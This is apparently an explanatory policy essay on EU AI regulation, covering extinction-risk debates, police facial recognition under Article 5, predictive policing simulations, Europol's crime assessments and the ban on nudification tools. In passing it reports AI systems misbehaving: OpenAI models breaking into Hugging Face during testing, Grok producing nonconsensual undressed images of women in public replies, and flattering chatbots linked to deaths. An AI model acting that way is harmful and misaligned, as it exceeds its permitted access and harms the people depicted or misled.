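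Talk of extinction might distract in several ways. The public might worry less about discrimination, or legislators and funders might spend less time and money on addressing it. Chief executives who talk about extinction might also gain a say in policy and use it to argue against rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the distraction objection into premises and examines whether talk of extinction caused each supposed effect. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves can distract from present harms, and that talk of extinction can too if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. Von der Leyen's passage was abstract. But she left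 current harms out without playing them down, which is a milder fault, and she followed the warning with a law that addresses them.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

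Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that no topic would get more lurid writing than another. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

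The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction objection is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
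|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How great would the impact be? (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

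The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one with a P value clearly below that threshold. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

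The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is consistent with distraction but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the published figures imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That range allows for a small distraction effect but not a large one. The paper's title is slightly bolder than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The second experiment was also the only one with European participants, and the article gives only a combined result for Britons and Americans.

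Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe when asked what AI could cause and how likely it was. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if catastrophe means human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to capture the difference.

These experiments tell us little about legislators. People can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and any time used to discuss loss of control is unavailable for hiring software. Officials also hear about extinction for months from advisers, lobbyists and colleagues, whereas the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals,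 but not as evidence about institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The history of the AI Act is evidence against the crudest version of the objection, because legislators kept the duties on hiring and credit software when they added duties on the most capable models. But staff and negotiating time are harder to expand than a legal text, and nobody knows what the negotiators would have done for benefit claimants with the hours they spent on general-purpose models.

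### What became of the proposals

The AI Act became law in 2024. The promise of early voluntary compliance became the AI Pact, which the Commission still listed in November 2025 among its measures to help apply the Act, according to a Council of the EU document.

The EU put far more money into computing power. It set up "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and help them use the machines. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported that nineteen already existed when officials were preparing much larger "gigafactories". The EU has committed tens of billions of euros to the gigafactories, but 59 entrepreneurs and scientists complained in November 2026 that this was still too little, as IO+ reported in *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The Commission has 36 people evaluating general-purpose models, and the contrast suggests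 that the EU budgeted much more in line with von der Leyen's hopes for AI than with the extinction warning.

The global panel also exists, under the United Nations, though von der Leyen was only one of several people who had called for such a body. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*), so the technology companies did not get the places von der Leyen had offered them. The panel's role is scientific, and it cannot regulate (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace of AI development*).

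The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, nearly three years after the address. It covers seven areas, one of which includes security and another human rights and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It describes harms ranging from sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users to the difficulty of controlling highly autonomous systems. Bengio said in the press release that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

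Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only when it had broad scientific consensus. That rule protects the report's credibility, but it favours harms that are already documented, much as the AI Act's criterion of past harm does. The panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for policymakers to act on it.

### "Human reasoning" within a year

Von der Leyen relied on AI developers again in 2025, and this time it got her into trouble. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025)). On 20 May, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she replaced "some" with "we", saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" had thought AI would approach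 human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

Von der Leyen was arguing that the EU cannot respond when the world changes because it fixes 90% of its budget in advance. She used AI as an example, followed by floods and heatwaves, and was not talking about danger. If she believed the forecast, it also had implications for the risk of losing control of AI, but she did not mention them.

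The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked for von der Leyen's sources in a freedom of information request. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used ChatGPT in writing the answer, which contained a link to the chatbot.

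On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim (MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)). They also asked her to check companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific advice (CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*). More than 200 people eventually signed. The letter's opening, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), names Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources and dismisses their forecasts as marketing. It does not name Bengio, who, if L'Indipendente described the Commission's answer correctly, was also a source and the only one with no AI company to promote. Even so, the views of three executives and one professor are weak support for a statement about what "we expect".

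A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is a more defensible claim than the one von der Leyen made. The spokesperson had a point about the wording, because AI can approach human reasoning while still being far from it. But a forecast that loose cannot be proved wrong, so it is of little use to a budget planner.

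The dispute revived the distraction objection, but critics who had complained about fear in 2023 now complained about hype. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the Commission was building speculation into policy. They pointed to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence. They also pointed to the EU's aim of tripling data centre capacity, when data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The Zurich experiments do not answer their argument, because it is about money and electricity, which are limited in a way that worry is not.

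Von der Leyen still listened to the developers. In September 2026 she backed a slowdown in frontier AI, citing calls for one from the companies' own chief executives, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

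## Police use of AI: facial recognition and crime prediction

Parliament and the member states disagreed over police use of AI while Vestager and von der Leyen differed over extinction risk. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained only four bans. Three were absolute, but the fourth, on live facial recognition by police in public places, had exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and serious crime. A 2021 working document from the Council of the EU describes the bans as "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation.

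### A general ban or a list of exceptions

Europe's data protection authorities wanted far stricter limits than the draft contained. On 21 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on it. *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021) announced their call for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. According to Computer Weekly, the ban covered faces, gait, voices, fingerprints, DNA and keystrokes in any context, so it would have applied to shops as well as the police. They also wanted to move some intrusive police systems from the high-risk list to the banned list, according to eucrim's *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*.

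Andrea Jelinek, the board's chair, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the supervisor, said that such systems mean "the end of anonymity in those places". To find one man with a camera, the police have to scan everyone who walks past it. A woman on her way to a demonstration cannot tell whether they are looking for a kidnapper or for her, and she may decide to go home. Strict rules on what the police do with her image will not change her mind unless she knows about the rules and believes the police will follow them.

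Governments argue that police should be able to use facial recognition to find a kidnapped child, a terrorist on the run or a murder suspect. If a station platform already has a camera and the police have a photograph of the missing child, it takes a very good reason to forbid them to connect the two. This argument is persuasive for a single emergency but less so for the equipment, which the police must buy, install and test beforehand and which stays in place afterwards. In December 2022 the EU's digital ministers agreed a Council position on the technology. *Remote biometric identification*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says this position would weaken the ban. Germany dissented, and reportedly Austria did too.

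Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live facial recognition. Its two negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Vestager, who wanted narrow exceptions, told the BBC that Parliament had "a much more principled position". She perhaps meant this partly as criticism, since she preferred getting 80% now to holding out for everything.

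Benifei and Tudorache gave up the full ban in the final negotiations of December 2023. The Act's exceptions are similar to those in the Commission's draft, but tighter. The draft would have let police search for suspects in 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years; the Act lists 16 kinds and raises that threshold to four years. Parliament also won bans that the Commission had not proposed, including one on some kinds of crime prediction. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic text, says campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important role in safeguarding rights during the process.

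### What Article 5 forbids and permits

The Act's term, "real-time remote biometric identification", means recognising people at a distance, by face or another bodily feature, while they are still there. The ban covers police use in any place open to the public, including stadiums and stations that people pay to enter. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the ban does not stop companies from selling the systems or putting them into service.

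The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first, also raised by the data protection authorities, is that a feeling of constant surveillance can keep people away from assemblies. The second, in *Recital 32*, is that technical errors can produce discriminatory results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, so police misuse and algorithmic discrimination overlap here.

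Police may nevertheless use live identification for three purposes, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a copy of the legal text:

1. To search for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To find or identify a suspect in one of the 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

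These exceptions apply only in member states that pass their own law allowing live identification, and that law may allow less than the Act does. Without such a law, a country's police are under the full ban that Parliament wanted.

### A missing child in a railway station

Suppose an eight-year-old named Lea disappears from a city's main railway station at 5 p.m. on a Friday, and the police want to use the station's cameras to search for her face.

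A live search by police in a station falls under the ban and needs an exception. Lea is a missing person, so the search fits the first exception. The police can use the software to look for her only if their country has also passed a law that permits such searches.

If it has, the force must already have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights. This can't be done properly at the last minute, so a force that has not prepared will be too late. The force must also register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency it can do this afterwards. It must also limit the search in time, place and persons. Searching this station tonight for Lea alone would be easy to defend, unlike searching every station in the country for a month.

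Normally a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. Since Lea may be on a train within minutes, the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and results.

When the system reports a match, an officer should still look at the girl before doing anything else. Suppose 60,000 people pass the cameras that evening and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 to Lea's photograph (both figures are invented). It will produce six false alerts, and at most one of the girls it flags will be Lea. Finding her is worth six short conversations with other families.

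If the police add photographs of 1,000 wanted people and each comparison carries the same chance of error, the expected number of false alerts rises to 6,000. In practice, the police would require a closer match before the system raised an alert, and would then miss more of the people they were looking for. The restriction to particular persons therefore protects the other passengers and keeps the search useful.

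The law also restricts whom the police can add to the watchlist. If they suspect a man of kidnapping Lea, they can probably search for him under the third exception, because it covers kidnapping. They cannot add the station's known pickpockets while the cameras are running.

The exception for missing people has no threshold of seriousness. If a woman leaves her husband and does not want him to find her, police may still consider her a missing person. Only the general test of necessity and proportionality could then prevent a live search for her.

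### Recordings, secret services and profiles

The Act treats facial recognition searches of recorded footage as a high-risk use rather than a banned one, with looser rules than for live facial recognition. Police looking for a suspect have 48 hours to request approval, which can come from an administrative authority. They need no approval to first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The suspected offence can be any crime, however minor. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but this rule starts only in December 2027 because it is a duty on users of high-risk systems.

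Other EU law applies in the meantime. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that police may collect biometric data only "where strictly necessary" (Mazzantini, 2026, *EU Court of Justice*). The case concerned fingerprinting and identification procedures, which police may not impose systematically.

In TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*, Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi calls the distinction between live and later searches largely procedural and says the threat to rights does not shrink because the police have more time to review the footage. She is surely right about protests, since the police can use recordings to identify marchers weeks later and trace where each went afterwards. Recordings are hardly the lesser problem, even though only a live search can lead officers to stop the wrong person on the spot.

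The national security exemption leaves a wider gap. A secret service could run its own cameras in Lea's station without meeting any of the conditions above, as long as it used them only for national security. The Act would apply if the police borrowed the system to catch a burglar, but an outsider would have trouble finding out that they had.

The ban on predicting crime solely from a profile or personality traits prohibits police from marking a 19-year-old as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. According to WilmerHale, police may use software to help assess his part in a particular burglary if objective, verifiable facts already link him to it. Because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on a profile or traits, a force that adds one solid fact to the profile can argue that the ban no longer applies.

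The ban applies to predictions about individuals. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally does not cover software that forecasts burglaries on a particular street on a given night, because such software does not assess any individual. Parliament had included location-based prediction in the bans it sought in 2023.

### How patrols return to the same streets

Several European forces have used forecasts of this kind. The Dutch police divide the country into 125-metre squares and colour each by its risk of crime. Forces in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have used Precobs, which looks for burglaries likely to lead to others nearby. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes both systems. The agency advises the EU's institutions and member states on rights. Because companies keep such software secret and detailed crime data are scarce in the EU,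 it built its own simple systems and ran them in an imaginary city.

It was looking for feedback loops, like the one that can arise when developers update a benefits model with the cases it picked out. Crime prediction software learns from police records, which depend partly on where it sends patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 80 officers patrol the first and 20 the second, and each officer records one offence a week. The records will show 80 offences in the first district and 20 in the second. A force that divides its patrols in proportion to the records will keep the same split and never discover that crime is equal. If the software gives the first district more than its proportional share, it will send 85 officers there next week and 90 the week after, until the second district has none.

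FRA assumed that police observe and record only a third of crimes, and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely. It kept the real crime rates constant during each simulation run. It compared a simple rule that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method. A second simulation used a model from earthquake forecasting and sent most patrols to the five areas with the highest predicted crime.

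| Areas | Real crime | Starting point | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | Patrols split 20/80 | Proportional | The split stays at 20/80 |
| 2 | Equal | Patrols split 20/80 | Naive Bayes | All patrols in the second area after about 40 weeks |
| 2 | Equal | Patrols split equally | Naive Bayes | All patrols in one area, which one being a matter of chance |
| 25 | Equal | Records show more crime in five areas | Earthquake model | Within a year, predictions rise for those five and fall elsewhere |
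| 25 | As in the records | Accurate records | Earthquake model | The software exaggerates crime in the top areas |

In the third row, each district won five of ten runs, after 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. The software had detected a pattern in what was only chance. The last row is more troubling because the loop occurred even with accurate records, so cleaning up old records may not prevent it. The simple rule also produced a runaway loop when real crime differed between the districts and victims reported little or none of it.

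Reports from victims help because they do not depend on where police patrol. When people in both districts reported crime at the same rate, the loops weakened. But when people in one district reported crime at more than twice the rate of the other, and real crime was nearly equal, most patrols could go to the district with less crime. The loop can therefore send too few patrols, as well as too many, to a neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police. In a separate FRA survey, a quarter of people who had not reported a burglary said they expected the police to do nothing.

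These results show that the loops can arise, but not how often they do in real cities. FRA's simulation assumes that officers never question a forecast and that patrols deter nobody. If burglars avoided the most heavily policed streets, recorded crime there would fall, which might weaken the loop. The simulated residents also have no ethnicity, so the misdirected patrols are evidence of discrimination only if the over-patrolled streets are home mostly to one group, which FRA considers a danger in segregated cities.

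The agency found partial remedies. Developers can add a mathematical penalty for extreme predictions, or count fewer of the crimes that officers find in the areas they already patrol most. FRA wanted lawmakers to make regular checks compulsory for high-risk systems. But the Act's high-risk list and its ban both deal with predictions about individuals, so neither covers the place-based systems that the agency simulated.

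### National laws and missing supervisors

The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after they took effect, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators use them. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), is based on them. The overview notes that the bans on certain police uses rest on the EU treaty's data protection article, while the other bans rest on the rules for the internal market. As a result, Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU law on justice and policing, can avoid some of the police rules.

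Sweden has used the Act's exceptions to respond to gang violence. Gangland shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The Swedish parliament approved a law, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, that allows police to use live facial recognition to find victims, dangerous offenders and suspects in serious crimes. Police need a court's permission, or must apply for it within 24 hours in urgent cases. The law is narrower than the Act on missing people, because police may search only for those they believe are victims of crime, and not for a woman who has chosen to leave her husband. It is also stricter about secret services, since the Swedish Security Service must carry out a rights assessment before it first uses the technology.

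Italy followed with a decree that limits live identification to specific threats and missing persons. The police must build a separate database for each event, delete it afterwards, and keep out pictures copied from the internet. The decree uses discretion that the AI Act leaves to national governments. Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* says the decree amends the Act, but a national government cannot amend an EU regulation.

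An Irish government bill would let the police use "biometric analysis", a term that EU law does not contain, to sort and search recorded footage. The independent senator Alice-Mary Higgins said the new term was a way to "sidestep" the judicial approval that the Act requires for identification. Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, answered that the Act applies directly whatever the Irish parliament does, and that analysis differs from identification because it does not compare people with a database (Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*). That distinction is real but offers limited comfort, because an officer could learn who an unnamed woman is without a database by following her through a day of footage to her front door.

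Hungary may be the hardest test of the ban. TechRadar reports that the authorities used biometric scanning to monitor people at the Budapest Pride march in 2025, when the ban already applied. If the scanning was live, probably no exception covers it, because joining a march is not one of the listed crimes.

FRA found that some member states had not yet set up the supervisors needed to enforce the ban. A secret search in one of those countries is unlikely to lead to a penalty. Each member state also decides whether the Act's fines apply to its own public bodies. FRA's report of 30 September 2026 covered police use of AI in seven countries, including Hungary, Italy and Ireland. ABC Color's *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación* (2026) quotes David Reichel, one of the report's authors, on how little is known about which techniques the police use.

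FRA also surveyed about 1,000 people at events and in public places. Of these, 29% said that knowing about such systems might make them stay away from a demonstration, and 37% feared that the authorities would use the data for unauthorised purposes. The 29% figure supports what Jelinek and Wiewiórowski argued in 2021, although the sample was small and people often do not act as they say they might in surveys.

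The agency does not ask for a general ban on these technologies. FRA's *Publications and Data* summarises the safeguards it wants in place before police start using them: defined purposes, limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies, independent oversight and rights assessments. The agency takes the exceptions as given but worries that they will grow. Its research showed "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine", according to a passage quoted in Biometric Update.

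### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition is fairly routine in Britain. London's Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people with its help in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. But in April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police had not breached human rights law, in a case brought by a campaigner and a community volunteer whom officers had wrongly detained after a match (Biometric Update's *Biometrics demand holds firm across core and emerging use cases*).

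The UK government is paying £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras in England and Wales. On 4 November 2026 it promised a law on police use of facial recognition and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching.

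Mahmood's best evidence comes from Croydon in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and police reported 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office gives no figure for similar districts without cameras. Mahmood also said the technology had helped take "thousands of dangerous criminals" off the streets, though the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition.

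At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 were apparently only there to attend the carnival. The stops would be hard to justify under Article 5, since being on a register does not make someone a suspect in a new crime or an imminent threat. Many people will still think they were worthwhile.

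Twelve British rights groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, have asked for limits that closely resemble the EU's. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, they would allow live facial recognition searches for missing people, trafficking victims, serious offenders and threats to life, if a judge or an independent authority approved each search. EDRi had opposed such exceptions in Brussels, arguing that they were too generous to the police. The Home Office plan does not limit searches to listed crimes or require a judge to approve each one. It would let officers use the cameras where they believe wanted people could be present.

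## Criminal use of AI: Europol and the EU's home affairs agenda

Police leaders worry far more about criminals using AI than about police forces misusing it, as one would expect from their jobs. Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, helps national forces fight cross-border crime by pooling their intelligence, supporting joint raids and publishing assessments of which crimes are growing. These assessments rank crimes only against other crimes, because measuring discrimination, such as biased loan refusals, and estimating the risk of human extinction are outside Europol's remit. The home affairs commissioner, who is responsible for policing and migration, deals with much the same issues. Ylva Johansson held that post until late 2024, when Magnus Brunner took over.

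### From workshops to investigations

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) carries the date 27 March 2023, five days after the pause letter. The agency's innovation lab had asked its own specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields to try out the chatbot and work out what criminals could do with it. (ChatGPT itself supplied the paper's definitions of artificial intelligence and deep learning.)

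Fraud was the clearest case, since a swindler with poor English could now write a convincing fake bank letter without the spelling mistakes that used to give him away. In cybercrime the chatbot could produce only basic tools, but people with no technical knowledge could use them. Child sexual abuse came up only in a list of subjects an offender might ask about. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, the specialists tried their examples again, and all of them still worked.

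Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT had told its specialists was already on the internet, but it worried that a beginner could learn much faster by asking follow-up questions. That is plausible, though the workshops tested what a criminal could do and could not show how many were doing it. Europol still spoke of a "grim outlook", a phrase Reuters used in its headline, *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023).

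Two years later Europol had better evidence. On 18 March 2025 it released *EU-SOCTA 2025*, its assessment of serious and organised crime, which draws on intelligence from EU countries and from police elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *How AI, corruption and digital tools fuel Europe’s criminal underworld*. In the foreword, Catherine De Bolle, then Europol's executive director, called organised crime "one of the greatest security threats facing the European Union today". She also said criminal networks were "more adaptable, and more dangerous than ever before", in a statement reproduced in European Interest's *Europol’s report reveals how organised crime’s DNA is changing*.

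AI was only one part of the threat Europol described, alongside corruption, violence and sabotage on behalf of foreign states. Europol said gangs used AI to write scam messages in many languages, impersonate people for blackmail and expand cheaply across borders. It also named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which had barely figured in 2023, according to MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*. The tenfold increase in the headline of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold* can't be a measurement, because criminal potential has no unit.

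According to Riehle (2026) in *IOCTA 2026*, Europol published its newest assessment, which covers internet crime in 2025, on 28 April 2026. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Fraudsters now use AI to pose as bank helpdesks or police officers, write scripts for call centres, and run voice chatbots that ring large numbers of people and pass the promising ones to a human swindler. Ransomware gangs, which steal or lock a company's data and demand money, use AI to help assemble their software.

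The assessment is less consistent on autonomous crime. One chapter describes AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves, as a "developing driver" of crime. According to another, criminals already use agents to run whole operations with little or no human involvement. Both could be true if only a few criminals have started doing this, but Europol describes no case. The forecast is plausible, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing a few months later.

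Europol describes its data as primarily qualitative. The core is intelligence from major investigations Europol supported, interpreted by its own experts. The table lists some of the main claims with the evidence given for them.

| Claim in the 2026 assessment | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| Reports of financial sexual extortion of children rose by about 70% | An American centre's count: 13,842 reports in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025, with or without AI |
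| More than 120 ransomware brands were active in 2025 | Europol's own count, with or without AI |
| Offenders sell AI-made abuse images across borders | An investigation with 273 suspects and 25 arrests |
| AI makes fraud faster and more convincing | Police reports and expert judgement, with no count |
| AI agents carry out whole crimes | Expert judgement, with no case described |

The firmest numbers are about crime in general, and the boldest claims about AI have the least evidence. Of the eight police operations that Europol describes in some detail, only the one against AI-made abuse images centred on AI. Criminals' use of AI is hard to count because they hide their methods, and victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the message that fooled them. Europol's experts may well be right about fraud, but they can't say how much of its growth is due to AI, which matters for choosing a remedy.

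In one of the eight operations, in October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who had been renting out 40,000 SIM cards, housed in some 1,200 devices, to other criminals. The customers used the phone numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud, and none of this needed AI. Europol says fraud networks can rebuild themselves indefinitely as long as they can legally buy and activate SIM cards in bulk. A minister who thinks of online fraud as an AI problem may target chatbots when a rule about SIM cards would protect more people.

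### AI-made sexual images

The investigation in the table is Operation Cumberland. A 28-year-old suspect produced AI-made images of child sexual abuse and ran a website that sold them by monthly subscription. Police arrested the site's administrator in Denmark in 2024. Customers came from 29 countries, and paying could also get them into a community of about 1,500 people who exchanged advice on making the images and avoiding detection. Police in 19 countries worked on the case and made most of the arrests in 2025. GZERO Media's *Europol warns of AI-powered organized crime* reported 24 arrests, while Europol now counts 25. By either count, police had arrested fewer than one in ten of the suspects they had identified.

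Some AI-made images of child sexual abuse are altered pictures of real children, who are then victims too. Wholly invented images also do harm, because investigators must spend time finding out whether there is a child to rescue. Suppose a seized computer holds 1,000 pictures, 20 of which show real children whom nobody has identified. An analyst who can examine 500 pictures a day will have seen them all in two days. If AI has brought the total to 50,000, she needs 100 days, and one of the children may be in danger throughout that time. Sorting software would shorten the search, but only if it can tell the real pictures from the rest.

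The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and has it removed, reported more than 260 times as many AI-made abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024, according to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*. An increase that large usually means there were very few such videos the year before, so it is better evidence of how quickly video tools improved than of AI's share of all abuse material.

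Attention shifted to adults in January 2026. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into it, to undress women in photographs, and Grok did so in public replies. Until then, people who wanted such pictures mostly had to find a specialised app. Now a woman could post a holiday photograph and find an altered version underneath it minutes later. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

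### What the new ban covers

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban such systems. The Council and Parliament both added equivalent bans to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators had a deal by 7 May. The timing suggests that Grok was a major reason for the ban, though the reasons given in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mention only "nudification" applications in general.

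Besides child sexual abuse material, the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent.

Almost any good image model could produce such pictures without safeguards, so legislators had to say when its provider is at fault. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) calls their answer "nuanced". An app that advertises undressing people without their consent is illegal because that is its purpose. A general photo editor is illegal if an ordinary user can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures out of it and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The editor stays legal if a determined user gets round up-to-date filters once, but the provider has to fix the problem when it learns of it.

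The user is at fault only if his purpose was to produce the forbidden material. Even then, the AI Act may not apply to him, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately. A man who fakes a nude picture of his former girlfriend at home is therefore liable only under criminal law, if at all. For material involving children, EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to extend the list of criminal offences to AI-made images, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

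The ban also has a gap. Many of the Grok pictures that led to the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear, but according to the European Union's explanation, it does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A provider could comply and still let strangers make pictures of a woman in her underwear without her consent. Legislators had a reason for this limit, since clothes shops want customers to see themselves in swimwear, but the consent requirement would have protected those shops anyway. The victim may still have a claim under national law on privacy or the use of her image.

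The Commission supervises Grok on X. The amending law gives it that role wherever an AI system is part of a very large online platform, so victims don't have to depend on whether their own country has set up an authority. The ban is weakest against the offenders in Operation Cumberland. Europol reports that people who make abuse images often run the models offline, where no provider can filter their requests. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the law allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how a system was released.

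### Why this harm and not the others

The ban began to apply nine months after the Council's position. The rules on hiring software will begin to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them in April 2021.

A woman shown in a fake nude picture knows that someone has wronged her, and anybody who sees the picture understands why without needing statistics. A woman rejected by hiring software sees only a polite email, and to prove discrimination she would need to know how the software treated hundreds of other applicants. Extinction would have no victims until it happened, and by then it would be too late for them to speak to a committee.

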